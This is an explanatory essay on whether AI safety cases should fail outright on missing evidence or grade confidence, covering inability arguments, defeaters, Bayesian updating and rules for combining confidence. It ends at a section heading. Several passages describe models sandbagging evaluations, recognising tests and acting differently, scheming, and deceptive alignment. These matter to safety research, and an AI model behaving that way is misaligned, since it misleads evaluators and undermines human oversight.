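# Graded versus all-or-nothing evidence standards in AI safety cases

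## What a safety case claims, and what it means for evidence to be missing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms in Britain have for decades written safety cases for regulators who can stop them operating. Since 2024, companies and research institutes have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A company executive, regulator or outside evaluator who reviews such a case is likely to find some of the evidence missing. The reviewer might then reject the case, accept it with less confidence, or set a minimum standard of evidence and grade any case that meets it. The choice depends partly on what the case claims and why the evidence is missing.

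### A small inability argument

Several papers on AI safety cases use the same example, hacking. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it is not good enough at cyberattacks. This is called an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version claiming that the system could not do serious harm even if it tried.

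The top-level claim, the case's overall conclusion, is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it. One is that, even without safeguards, the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable in any realistic setting. The other is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, meaning attacks unlike any known kind.

To support the subclaim about conventional attacks, the developer starts from a concrete scenario, such as a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test this scenario for real, so the developer uses "capture the flag" challenges instead, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set of challenges covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The developer also needs to know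 how people at different skill levels score without the model. If the model cannot bring the non-expert up to the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker, the developer concludes that the model gives no meaningful help in this scenario. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest scenarios, since a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones.

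The subclaim about novel attacks rests on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline, with no test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises this part of the template because it puts evidence directly under a claim with no argument to connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that bridges what we know and what we claim. Without that rule, a reviewer cannot tell how much a missing document weakens the claim.

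A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a police report of a novice who broke into a water company's network with the model's help. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. Goemans and colleagues raise one against their own template: evaluators under commercial pressure could choose challenges the model is bad at. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the challenges the model failed might not predict what it can do against a real network.

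A developer can remove a defeater by improving the test or changing the system. Some defeaters will remain, and these count as residual doubts only once someone has assessed and accepted the risk they pose. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers of safety-critical systems check whether the risk from every remaining defeater has been assessed.

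### From reactors to language models

Accidents drove much of the early history of safety cases. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and its inspectorate to the 1957 fire at the Windscale plutonium works. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, also in the nuclear industry. An Act of that year requires every nuclear plant to have a licence before it operates, and Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) explains that a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. After an explosion killed 28 people at Flixborough in England and a chemical disaster struck Seveso in Italy, new rules in 1984 required manufacturers handling dangerous substances to write similar reports.

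The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was to make operators submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Operators finished doing so in November 1995, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). Britain's railways also adopted safety cases. In all these regimes, the operator writes the case and an independent regulator examines it and may prohibit the activity if there are serious shortcomings. Wilkinson adds that few if any safety cases are ever complete, since every installation has something left to improve.

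AI safety cases date from 2024, when the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) announced a research programme on them in *Safety cases at AISI*. The institute noted that Anthropic's safety policy already mentioned "affirmative cases" and that Google DeepMind's framework already called for a "safety case with red team validation", a red team being a group that tries to break the safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

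Engineers design a reactor to a specification, so they can list in advance most of what they need to show. But AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out, which makes it hard to say when the evidence is complete and harder still to say how much is missing.

### What comes in degrees and what does not

In this process, the evidence, the reviewer's confidence in the claim, the claim itself and the decision can each be graded or binary, and they are easy to confuse.

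A single capture-the-flag challenge gives a binary result, because the model either finds the flag or does not. A set of challenges gives a score, and how strongly that score supports the claim also varies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports on one Google DeepMind case in which the tests only weakly supported the stronger claims, including the claim that the AI lacked top human-level "stealth".

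Confidence is the probability a reviewer assigns to a claim being true, and doubt is 100% minus that probability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as certain once the developer has substantiated it. They suggest that attaching probabilities to the claims might be more accurate.

The claim itself may also contain a probability, which is easily confused with confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can add that the prediction deserves 95% confidence. That figure describes the forecaster's reliability and is not part of the claim about the weather. Similarly, a developer might claim that the chance of cyber misuse costing more than $1 billion is below 1%. That claim is either true or false,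 and a reviewer might be 80% confident in it. Barrett and colleagues see a trade-off between making a sweeping claim ("no cyber risk") with little confidence and making a weaker, numerical claim with more. Goemans and colleagues chose the qualitative word "unacceptable" for their own top-level claim because, they argued, nobody could yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI.

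The decision is usually binary, to release the model or hold it back, though the company can also release it in stages. OpenAI's new guidelines show how a binary decision can rest on graded material. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague from outside the training team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety argument and independently assesses the risk. The file, with its estimates and disagreements, then goes to senior leaders, any one of whom can veto the training run.

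To make a yes-or-no decision, the leaders only need a threshold for how much confidence is enough. Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, also uses thresholds for individual pieces of evidence. Reviewers weigh each piece by degree and, once it is weighty enough, proceed as if the claim it supports were true. The need for a final yes-or-no decision therefore doesn't by itself justify an all-or-nothing standard for evidence.

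### Four kinds of missing evidence

Evidence is missing when the case needs it and the reviewer has nothing usable. Unfavorable evidence doesn't count as missing, so if the model captures flags that the developer said it could not, the reviewer has evidence against the claim. Evidence can be missing in four ways.

Evidence is sometimes missing because nobody has gathered it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* presents an illustrative safety case for a company called RobotCorp, but cannot assess the support for some of the case's newer branches because the evidence does not yet exist. Goemans and colleagues leave several premises of their template as bare assumptions, including that they have identified every important way a test might understate a model's abilities.

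Sometimes the evidence exists and someone withholds it. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Audrey Tang (2026) observes that when a laboratory publishes its safety assessments, outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one they are using or that the test transcript is complete. A company can also withhold part of the evidence and disclose that it has done so. Anthropic now gives staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, close access to its risk teams. In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, Neely (2026) notes that Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports, but only in predefined categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. Readers of a redacted report therefore lack information that METR's staff have seen. Governments also withhold information. Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer may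 miss an attack method because it is kept secret for national security reasons.

Some evidence is impossible to obtain, or at least to obtain in time. The subclaim about novel attacks is the clearest case, since a developer cannot build a test for an attack that no one has thought of. Similarly, AISI notes that anyone writing a safety case today for future models would have to assume the results of experiments that have not been run yet.

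Last, a developer may run a test, report the result and learn later that the test was invalid. Usually the evaluators failed to get the model's best performance because they gave it poor prompts or none of the tools that a real attacker would use. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues' 2024 judgement that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging now looks dated. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, models can behave differently in testing and in deployment. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether a model recognises tests and adjusts to them. An invalid test is the most awkward of the four gaps for a reviewer, because the safety case appears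 to contain the evidence.

### How far one test moves a belief

To see what a missing test costs, it helps to know what the test would have contributed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. For a model that has passed a safety test, it reads:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(pass)

The vertical bar means "given". P(dangerous) is the prior probability, which the reviewer assigns to the model being dangerous before seeing the test result. P(pass) is the overall chance of a pass, counting both safe and dangerous models.

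Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, and that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, and 855 of the safe ones pass. If the test is weak and a dangerous model passes it 30% of the time, 30 dangerous models also pass, so 30 of the 885 models that pass are dangerous, or 3.4%. If the test is strong and a dangerous model passes only 5% of the time, 5 of the 860 models that pass are dangerous, or 0.6%.

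The tests differ in their likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that the model is safe, a pass on the weak test has a ratio of 95 to 30, or about 3.2, and a pass on the strong test has a ratio of 19. The reviewer began with odds of 9 to 1 that the model was safe. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives new odds of 28.5 to 1 after a pass on the weak test and 171 to 1 after a pass on the strong one.

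| Evidence | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | n/a | n/a | 10% |
| Pass on a weak test | 30% | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| Pass on a strong test | 5% | 19 | 0.6% |
| Pass on a test that dangerous models can fool completely | 95% | 1 | 10% |

The last row shows an invalid test, which a dangerous model passes as often as a safe one. Passing it leaves the probability of danger where it would be with no test at all. But a model that fails the strong test has a 68% chance of being dangerous, so a reviewer should not treat a failed test the same as an absent one.

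The weak test raises the reviewer's confidence that the model is safe from 90% to 96.6%. Barrett and colleagues recommend judging evidence by how much it changes confidence, since a high final figure may only reflect a high starting one.

A cut-off turns these probabilities into a decision. A reviewer who will tolerate a 1% chance of danger approves the model only after the strong test, while one who will tolerate 5% approves it after either test. Both refuse an untested model. The right cut-off depends on how much harm would come from approving a dangerous model and from refusing a safe one. The 10% figure for an untested model assumes that the absence of a test is uninformative. If the developer ran the test and hid the result, 10% is too low.

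Safety case standards can treat missing evidence in three ways. Under an all-or-nothing standard, a case fails if any required evidence is missing, however good the rest is. Under a graded standard, missing evidence lowers the reviewer's confidence in the claim, and the decision depends on how much confidence remains. Under a combined standard, a case must first meet a fixed minimum, and the reviewer grades confidence in the claim only if it does.

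## The case for treating missing evidence as disqualifying

The simplest argument for an all-or-nothing standard is that when a conclusion depends on several premises all being true, evidence for some of them cannot make up for having none for another. In the cyber example, the top-level claim requires both that the model gives no meaningful help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Suppose the developer's tests make a reviewer 99% confident in the first subclaim, but no evidence bears on the second. The probability that both are true could then be anywhere from zero to 99%, depending mostly on the reviewer's guess about novel attacks. More tests of conventional attacks would only raise the upper limit slightly.

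Some assurance theorists define a good argument as one whose justification is indefeasible, meaning that its authors have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment. A safety case that lacks an important test cannot meet that definition, because the test's result might change the assessment.

The logical argument covers only the premises a conclusion needs, and engineers often add backups so that it needs fewer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard calculation that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. So an attacker who beats each of two independent safeguards once in 100 attempts beats both once in 10,000. If the evidence for one safeguard is missing, the reviewer can still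 rely on the other and put the risk at one in 100. That may be too high, but the case still supports a weaker conclusion. Anyone who wants an all-or-nothing standard therefore has to say which evidence is required and which is only a backup.

### Developers write their own cases

Reviewers also have reason to distrust what a developer chooses to submit. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, warns in her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. If they set out to prove it safe, they will focus on the evidence that supports them (confirmation bias). *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post about one of her talks, quotes her advice that the goal should be "exploration" and not "confirmation".

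Barrett and colleagues have the same worry about AI. They describe writing a safety case for one's own system as motivated reasoning, in which the developer tries to make the strongest case that the system is safe instead of asking impartially whether it is. They also expect overconfidence and groupthink to play a part.

The usual remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends assuming that a system is unsafe unless someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. This presumption alone doesn't settle how to treat missing evidence, since a reviewer could start with low confidence and still raise it step by step. Developers also control which evidence exists, which is a stronger reason to treat gaps as disqualifying. If good results in one area can offset missing evidence in another, a developer can test where the model does well and skip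 the rest, whereas a list of required evidence removes that choice.

Leveson goes further and would not certify any system on the basis of an argument for its safety, however complete. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies to her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating North Sea oil and gas, accepts her point about confirmation bias but says that Britain and Australia deal with it by having a capable regulator challenge every offshore case. That answer works less well when the reviewers are the developer's own staff, as under OpenAI's guidelines.

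### Harm that nobody can correct

Most safety rules improve because people learn from accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Society could survive these collapses while it learned. If an AI system caused human extinction or permanently took control from people, nobody could revise the rules afterwards.

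Feakins and colleagues point out that harm on this scale is hard to handle with ordinary risk assessment, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, so multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. Taken literally, that would rule out every system, however good its evidence. They address this with a principle from British regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It lets the person responsible accept a remaining risk if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

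The argument is more useful if the harm is very large but finite. Suppose the possible harm is so great that the reviewer in the earlier example will tolerate only a 0.25% chance that the model is dangerous. A pass on the strong test leaves that chance at 0.6%, which is still too high. Passes on two such tests lower it to about 0.03% if the tests' errors are independent, so the case fails if either test is missing. A reviewer who grades evidence but tolerates very little risk can therefore make the same decisions as one who applies an all-or-nothing standard.

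### Lists and numbers under pressure

A list of required evidence may also withstand commercial pressure better than a confidence figure. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, wrote that some American companies were promoting safety cases as a way around strict procedural standards. She wrote that they seemed to think they could put anything in a safety case and spend less on hazard analysis. She argued that a company following a prescribed process cannot choose what it tells the regulator.

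Leveson was comparing safety cases with procedures, not with numbers, but her reasoning also applies here. Suppose a release requires 95% confidence and the reviewers arrive at 93%. An executive with a launch date to meet can ask them to reconsider one assumption, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the reviewers were right to agree. If the rule instead requires a particular test, anyone who checks can see whether it was run.

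Wilkinson disputes her account of the motives, at least for the North Sea. He writes that complying with the safety case rules there was neither cheap nor easy. The Piper Alpha inquiry concluded that the industry needed both broad goals and prescriptive rules. He also argues that rules alone could never have kept up with changes in technology. Prescription suits American nuclear submarines because there are only a few classes of them and one organisation runs them all, while oil platforms differ widely. Frontier AI changes faster than either, so a list written for one generation of models may leave out a test that the next generation needs, and a company that writes its own list can also change it.

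### What AI safety cases leave out

The more evidence is missing now, the more an all-or-nothing standard would block. Feakins and colleagues compared AI safety case research, including work from AISI and the leading developers, with established practice in other industries. Besides the gaps in argument already described, they found that the AI cases contain little evidence from before the model was finished. The main argument in these cases is that a model is safe to release because its developer cannot find dangerous behaviour in it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument. For AI, similar evidence might cover what a developer removed from the training data, or whether managers considered the risks of a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning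 harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also found the analysis of hazards inconsistent. One influential paper counts an event as a catastrophe only if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal, which is a well-known hazard, becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches that level, and who would decide. Engineers in other industries can use standards to work out what a particular system must achieve, but frontier AI has few such standards. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also reports important gaps, and attributes them more to the state of the field than to the company.

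To fill these gaps, Feakins and colleagues propose that developers identify each hazard, try to eliminate it or reduce its risk, log what they did and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. Their example covers two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer must supply evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. But they do not say that a case with a gap must fail. They accept residual risk, and they object to turning safety cases into rigid standards because they think a safety case should change as the system does.

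### Proof before development

Some researchers demand much more. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. It has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings and covers every future effect relevant to safety.
- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public would decide collectively how much risk to allow.
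- A verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. It can supply a formal proof or, failing that, an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

They call systems that meet these conditions "guaranteed safe AI". Passing tests would not be enough to qualify, because testers can miss serious failures. Evaluators spent months examining ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results are also a reliable guide only if the model faces similar conditions in use, and they can mislead if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) likewise argues that evaluations can prove that problems are present but not that they are absent. It proposes that a powerful AI should search for the proof of its own safety. People would then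 need to understand only the specification and the proof-checking program, which might be a few hundred lines long.

Leveson agrees that looking for problems cannot prove there are none, but she concludes that trying to prove a system safe is futile and that engineers should instead put their effort into designing it safely from the start. Her work therefore supports a list of required steps much better than it supports a demand for proof.

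Even a guarantee of this kind leaves some doubt. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A system that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 90% if ε is 0.1% and n is 100. The standard is all-or-nothing in that a developer must supply all three parts, but the resulting guarantee is still probabilistic.

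Writing the specification may be harder than finding the proof. For a self-driving car, the specification might consist of traffic rules and limits on physical harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a robust specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding work on such guarantees. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes how the programme changed. In early 2024 it aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". By May 2026, AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement looked less likely. The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical verification, and chose cybersecurity as its first focus.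 It still aims to make proofs easier to produce and more widely useful, but no longer relies on governments agreeing to require them.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a different kind of evidence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will do this safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it (full text in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement does not specify what test or proof would suffice or how to measure consensus. Public support is a matter of consent and is not evidence that the system is safe.

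### Would any system pass?

If the missing evidence that Feakins and colleagues describe were disqualifying, nearly every current AI safety case would fail, and the standard might amount to a ban. Supporters of the statement differ over the word "ban". Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that experts want to ban a race to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. As long as nobody can meet the conditions, such a demand has the same practical effect as a ban.

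Requiring formal proof would also rule out some safe systems. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. As a partial answer, it suggests attaching a separate, easier-to-check proof to each action. A more practical objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. They add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, probably no other method can ensure it either. That is a fair answer to people who think ordinary testing can provide the same assurance, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the model.

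In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered what it would take to show that an AI company's total existential risk over its lifetime was below about 0.25%. He was thinking of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work that people can do remotely. The company would need security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing the model, and it would have to deal with scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims of its own.

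Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that all the evidence on scheming will look quite favourable. Even then, he might put the probability of scheming at around 3%, or odds of about 32 to 1 against it. To reduce the risk to 0.25%, or odds of 399 to 1, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1, by Greenblatt's rounded figure. This could be more evidence that the model isn't scheming, or evidence that the company could control the model even if it were. But he gives a 40% chance that even a tenfold improvement from control would be infeasible without making the company uncompetitive. Overall, he puts the chance that companies will produce such safety cases at less than 20% if they build this kind of AI within four years.

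Greenblatt also doubts that a company would stop work because it could not make the case. He thinks a relatively careful company probably shouldn't stop alone, because it could use its AI to reduce the risks from less careful rivals. He acknowledges that estimates of scheming depend heavily on people's starting beliefs, so another reviewer could reach quite different figures.

Someone who favours an all-or-nothing standard can accept every one of these numbers and conclude that nobody should build such AI yet. The disagreement is then about what happens after a refusal. Greenblatt's argument is strong if only one company applies the standard, because its rivals carry on. A law binding every major developer would largely remove the worry about rivals, but Greenblatt sets that possibility aside because he thinks governments are unlikely to act strongly enough in time.

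### Passing on paper

A developer can also satisfy a checklist without making anything safer. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Its example is the safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft, and Leveson also uses the Nimrod accident to argue against safety cases. But the engineer Les Chambers, replying to her on the mailing list, argued that prescribed processes have the same weakness, because a developer can run a required test and produce "beautiful paperwork" whether or not the test reveals anything about the product.

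An AI model would meet the requirement even if the test it passed was invalid. The obvious fix is to require evidence that each test could have caught a dangerous model. Reviewers would then have to judge how likely each test was to catch one, which is a matter of degree.

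## The case for calibrated partial confidence

Evidence for a safety claim is always incomplete. Supporters of a graded standard think reviewers judge how much confidence it justifies even under an all-or-nothing standard, and should do so openly. Reviewers should state that confidence and compare it with the level the stakes require. The figures should also be calibrated, so that claims given 90% confidence turn out to be true about 90% of the time.

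Barrett and colleagues point out that a stated figure would also help the developer decide when to stop testing, since a less dangerous system needs less assurance. The aircraft software standard DO-178C sets five levels of assurance, with level A for the software that poses the greatest risk. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so each developer has to decide how much assurance is enough.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, defend putting numbers on confidence. They recall that American decision-makers planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. They concede that numbers can mislead too. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold.

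*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also discusses Challenger, and argues that risk managers usually have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from expert opinion. They cannot avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. An AI company's reviewers are in that position, because holding a model back is also a decision. Calculating what follows from these probabilities does not show whether anyone can calibrate them for AI.

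### When every claim must be true

A reviewer first assigns a probability to each claim that rests directly on evidence. The reviewer then combines these into a probability for the claim they support, and repeats this step up to the top-level claim. The right way to combine the probabilities depends on how the claims support the conclusion.

Suppose the conclusion requires several claims to be true together. If they are independent, so that learning about one tells the reviewer nothing about the others, the reviewer can multiply their probabilities. This is the product rule:

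P(conclusion) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

Three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% give 61.2%.

A reviewer who cannot assume independence can add up the doubts instead:

doubt(conclusion) ≤ doubt(claim 1) + doubt(claim 2) + … + doubt(claim n)

For the same three claims, the doubts are 10%, 15% and 20%, so the total doubt is at most 45% and confidence is at least 55%. This bound holds however the claims are related. In the worst case, no two of the claims are ever false together, and the total doubt is exactly 45%. If the doubts add up to more than 100%, the rule guarantees only that confidence is at least zero, which is not a useful bound.

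Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a small part of the cyber safety case from Goemans and colleagues, the part about novel attacks. It claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three subclaims support this:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within a day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
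- They take the model offline within a day of the top-level claim becoming false.

The fragment also has four side-claims, which are conditions that must hold for a step in the argument to work, bringing the total to seven parts. Barrett and colleagues gave the three subclaims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, given the evidence for each, and assigned probabilities to the side-claims as well. With these figures, the product rule gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

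They next asked how much confidence each part would need for the whole fragment to reach 95%. If all seven parts have the same probability p, the two rules give:

Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.29%

Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%

To be 95% confident in the fragment as a whole, the reviewer needs about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult for any of the claims. The fragment is also only a small piece of a full safety case, and with 50 independent parts, each would need about 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues add that 95% overall may still be too low when the possible harm is severe.

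This result is awkward for supporters of a graded standard, because an honest grade may be low enough to lead to the same refusal as an all-or-nothing rule. Both rules also penalise thoroughness. A developer who states a hidden assumption as a separate claim adds another doubt, which lowers the calculated confidence even though the system is no more dangerous. Assurance 2.0 allows reviewers to correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues warn that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

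Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed both rules, and they no longer recommend either for general use. They do think the product is right for this fragment, though, because its claims form a chain in which each step follows the success of the one before. For a chain, the exact formula is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If A has a 90% probability, B has an 89% probability given A, and C has a 95% probability given both, the probability that all three are true is 76.1%. The subclaims in the cyber fragment are already conditional, since the five days for updating the safety case begin only when staff detect an attack. Multiplying their probabilities is therefore correct, and the developer would need better evidence or faster procedures to raise the result.

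### Several lines of evidence for one claim

Confidence can rise when different kinds of evidence support the same claim. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls this an "alternative" argument. If a system has passed its tests and engineers have also verified it mathematically, some confidence remains even if the tests turn out to be worthless.

Bloomfield and Rushby take the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might do so after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim. Static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the reviewer multiplies the doubts:

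doubt(claim) = doubt after testing × doubt after analysis

Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. But the reviewer may not be sure that the methods are independent. If the reviewer is 90% confident that they are, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% to get about 89.5%.

The 89.5% figure is lower than the 95% that testing provided alone because the calculation gives the combined evidence no credit if the independence assumption is false. But even if static analysis only repeated what testing had already shown, the reviewer would still have 95% confidence from the tests. With 90% confidence in independence, allowing for that gives 90% × 99.5% + 10% × 95%, or about 99%. The 89.5% is therefore very cautious, and a reviewer who took it literally would have more confidence if they ignored the static analysis.

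The independence assumption matters most when each line of evidence is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby show that two lines with 49% confidence each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if they don't overlap at all. For example, an AI developer might combine capture-the-flag challenges with a trial in which novices attempt realistic attacks with the model's help. If the model is deliberately underperforming, it could mislead the evaluators in both, and the second result would add little even though the tests look different.

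Multiplying doubts can also mislead because each confidence figure may already include what the reviewer believed before seeing any evidence. Suppose a reviewer begins 90% confident that a model is safe, and either of two independent tests alone would raise that to 95%. Multiplying the two 5% doubts leaves a doubt of only 0.25%. Under Bayes' rule, the first test raises the odds of safety from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. A second test with the same ratio raises them to about 40 to 1, which leaves a doubt of 2.4%, nearly ten times as much. The results differ because multiplying the doubts counts the reviewer's initial optimism twice. The two methods nearly agree if the reviewer starts at 50%, so multiplying is reasonable for someone with no strong opinion beforehand.

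### Separate hazards

For a system that faces several separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby weight the confidence in each part of the argument by its share of the total risk:

confidence = weight 1 × confidence 1 + weight 2 × confidence 2 + …

In their example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, another alone for 30%, and everything else, including both hazards at once, for 10%. Confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%. Weighting each confidence by its share of the risk gives 54% + 28.5% + 8%, or 90.5%. Multiplying this by the 99% confidence that the three parts cover everything without overlapping gives an overall confidence of 89.6%.

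The weighted sum gives the probability that the system will cope with whichever hazard arises. If the parts are independent, the product rule gives a probability of only 68.4% that it could cope with all three. A developer who claims that a model is safe against every listed hazard needs the second, lower figure.

The weighted sum also falls only slightly when evidence for a small part of the risk is missing. If the developer had no evidence for the last 10% of the risk, and the reviewer gave that part no credit, the sum would fall only from 90.5% to 82.5%. The researchers Graydon and Holloway have criticised confidence calculations partly because strong evidence elsewhere can hide one very weak part.

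Bloomfield and Rushby apply the different rules to one set of figures, with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Rule | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Every claim must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | At least 55% |
| Product | Every claim must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Conditional chain | Every claim must be true, and each depends on the ones before | 76.1%, if the second and third rise to 89% and 95% once the earlier ones hold |
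| Weighted sum | The claims cover separate hazards | 86.5%, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% |
| Product of doubts | Independent lines of evidence support one claim | 99.7% |

The results range from 55% to 99.7%, so a stated confidence means little unless the reviewer also explains how the parts of the argument fit together.

When the parts of an argument are too interdependent for any of these rules, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of what depends on what, with a table of probabilities for each part. They illustrate it with software tests that rely on a "test oracle", the reference that determines whether an output is correct. With their invented figures, a faulty program passes the tests 33% of the time, largely because the oracle is unreliable. If the developer must first show that the specification is clear enough to test against, the rate falls to 13%. A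 reviewer can use such a network to work out which missing evidence is most worth gathering.

### When the argument itself is wrong

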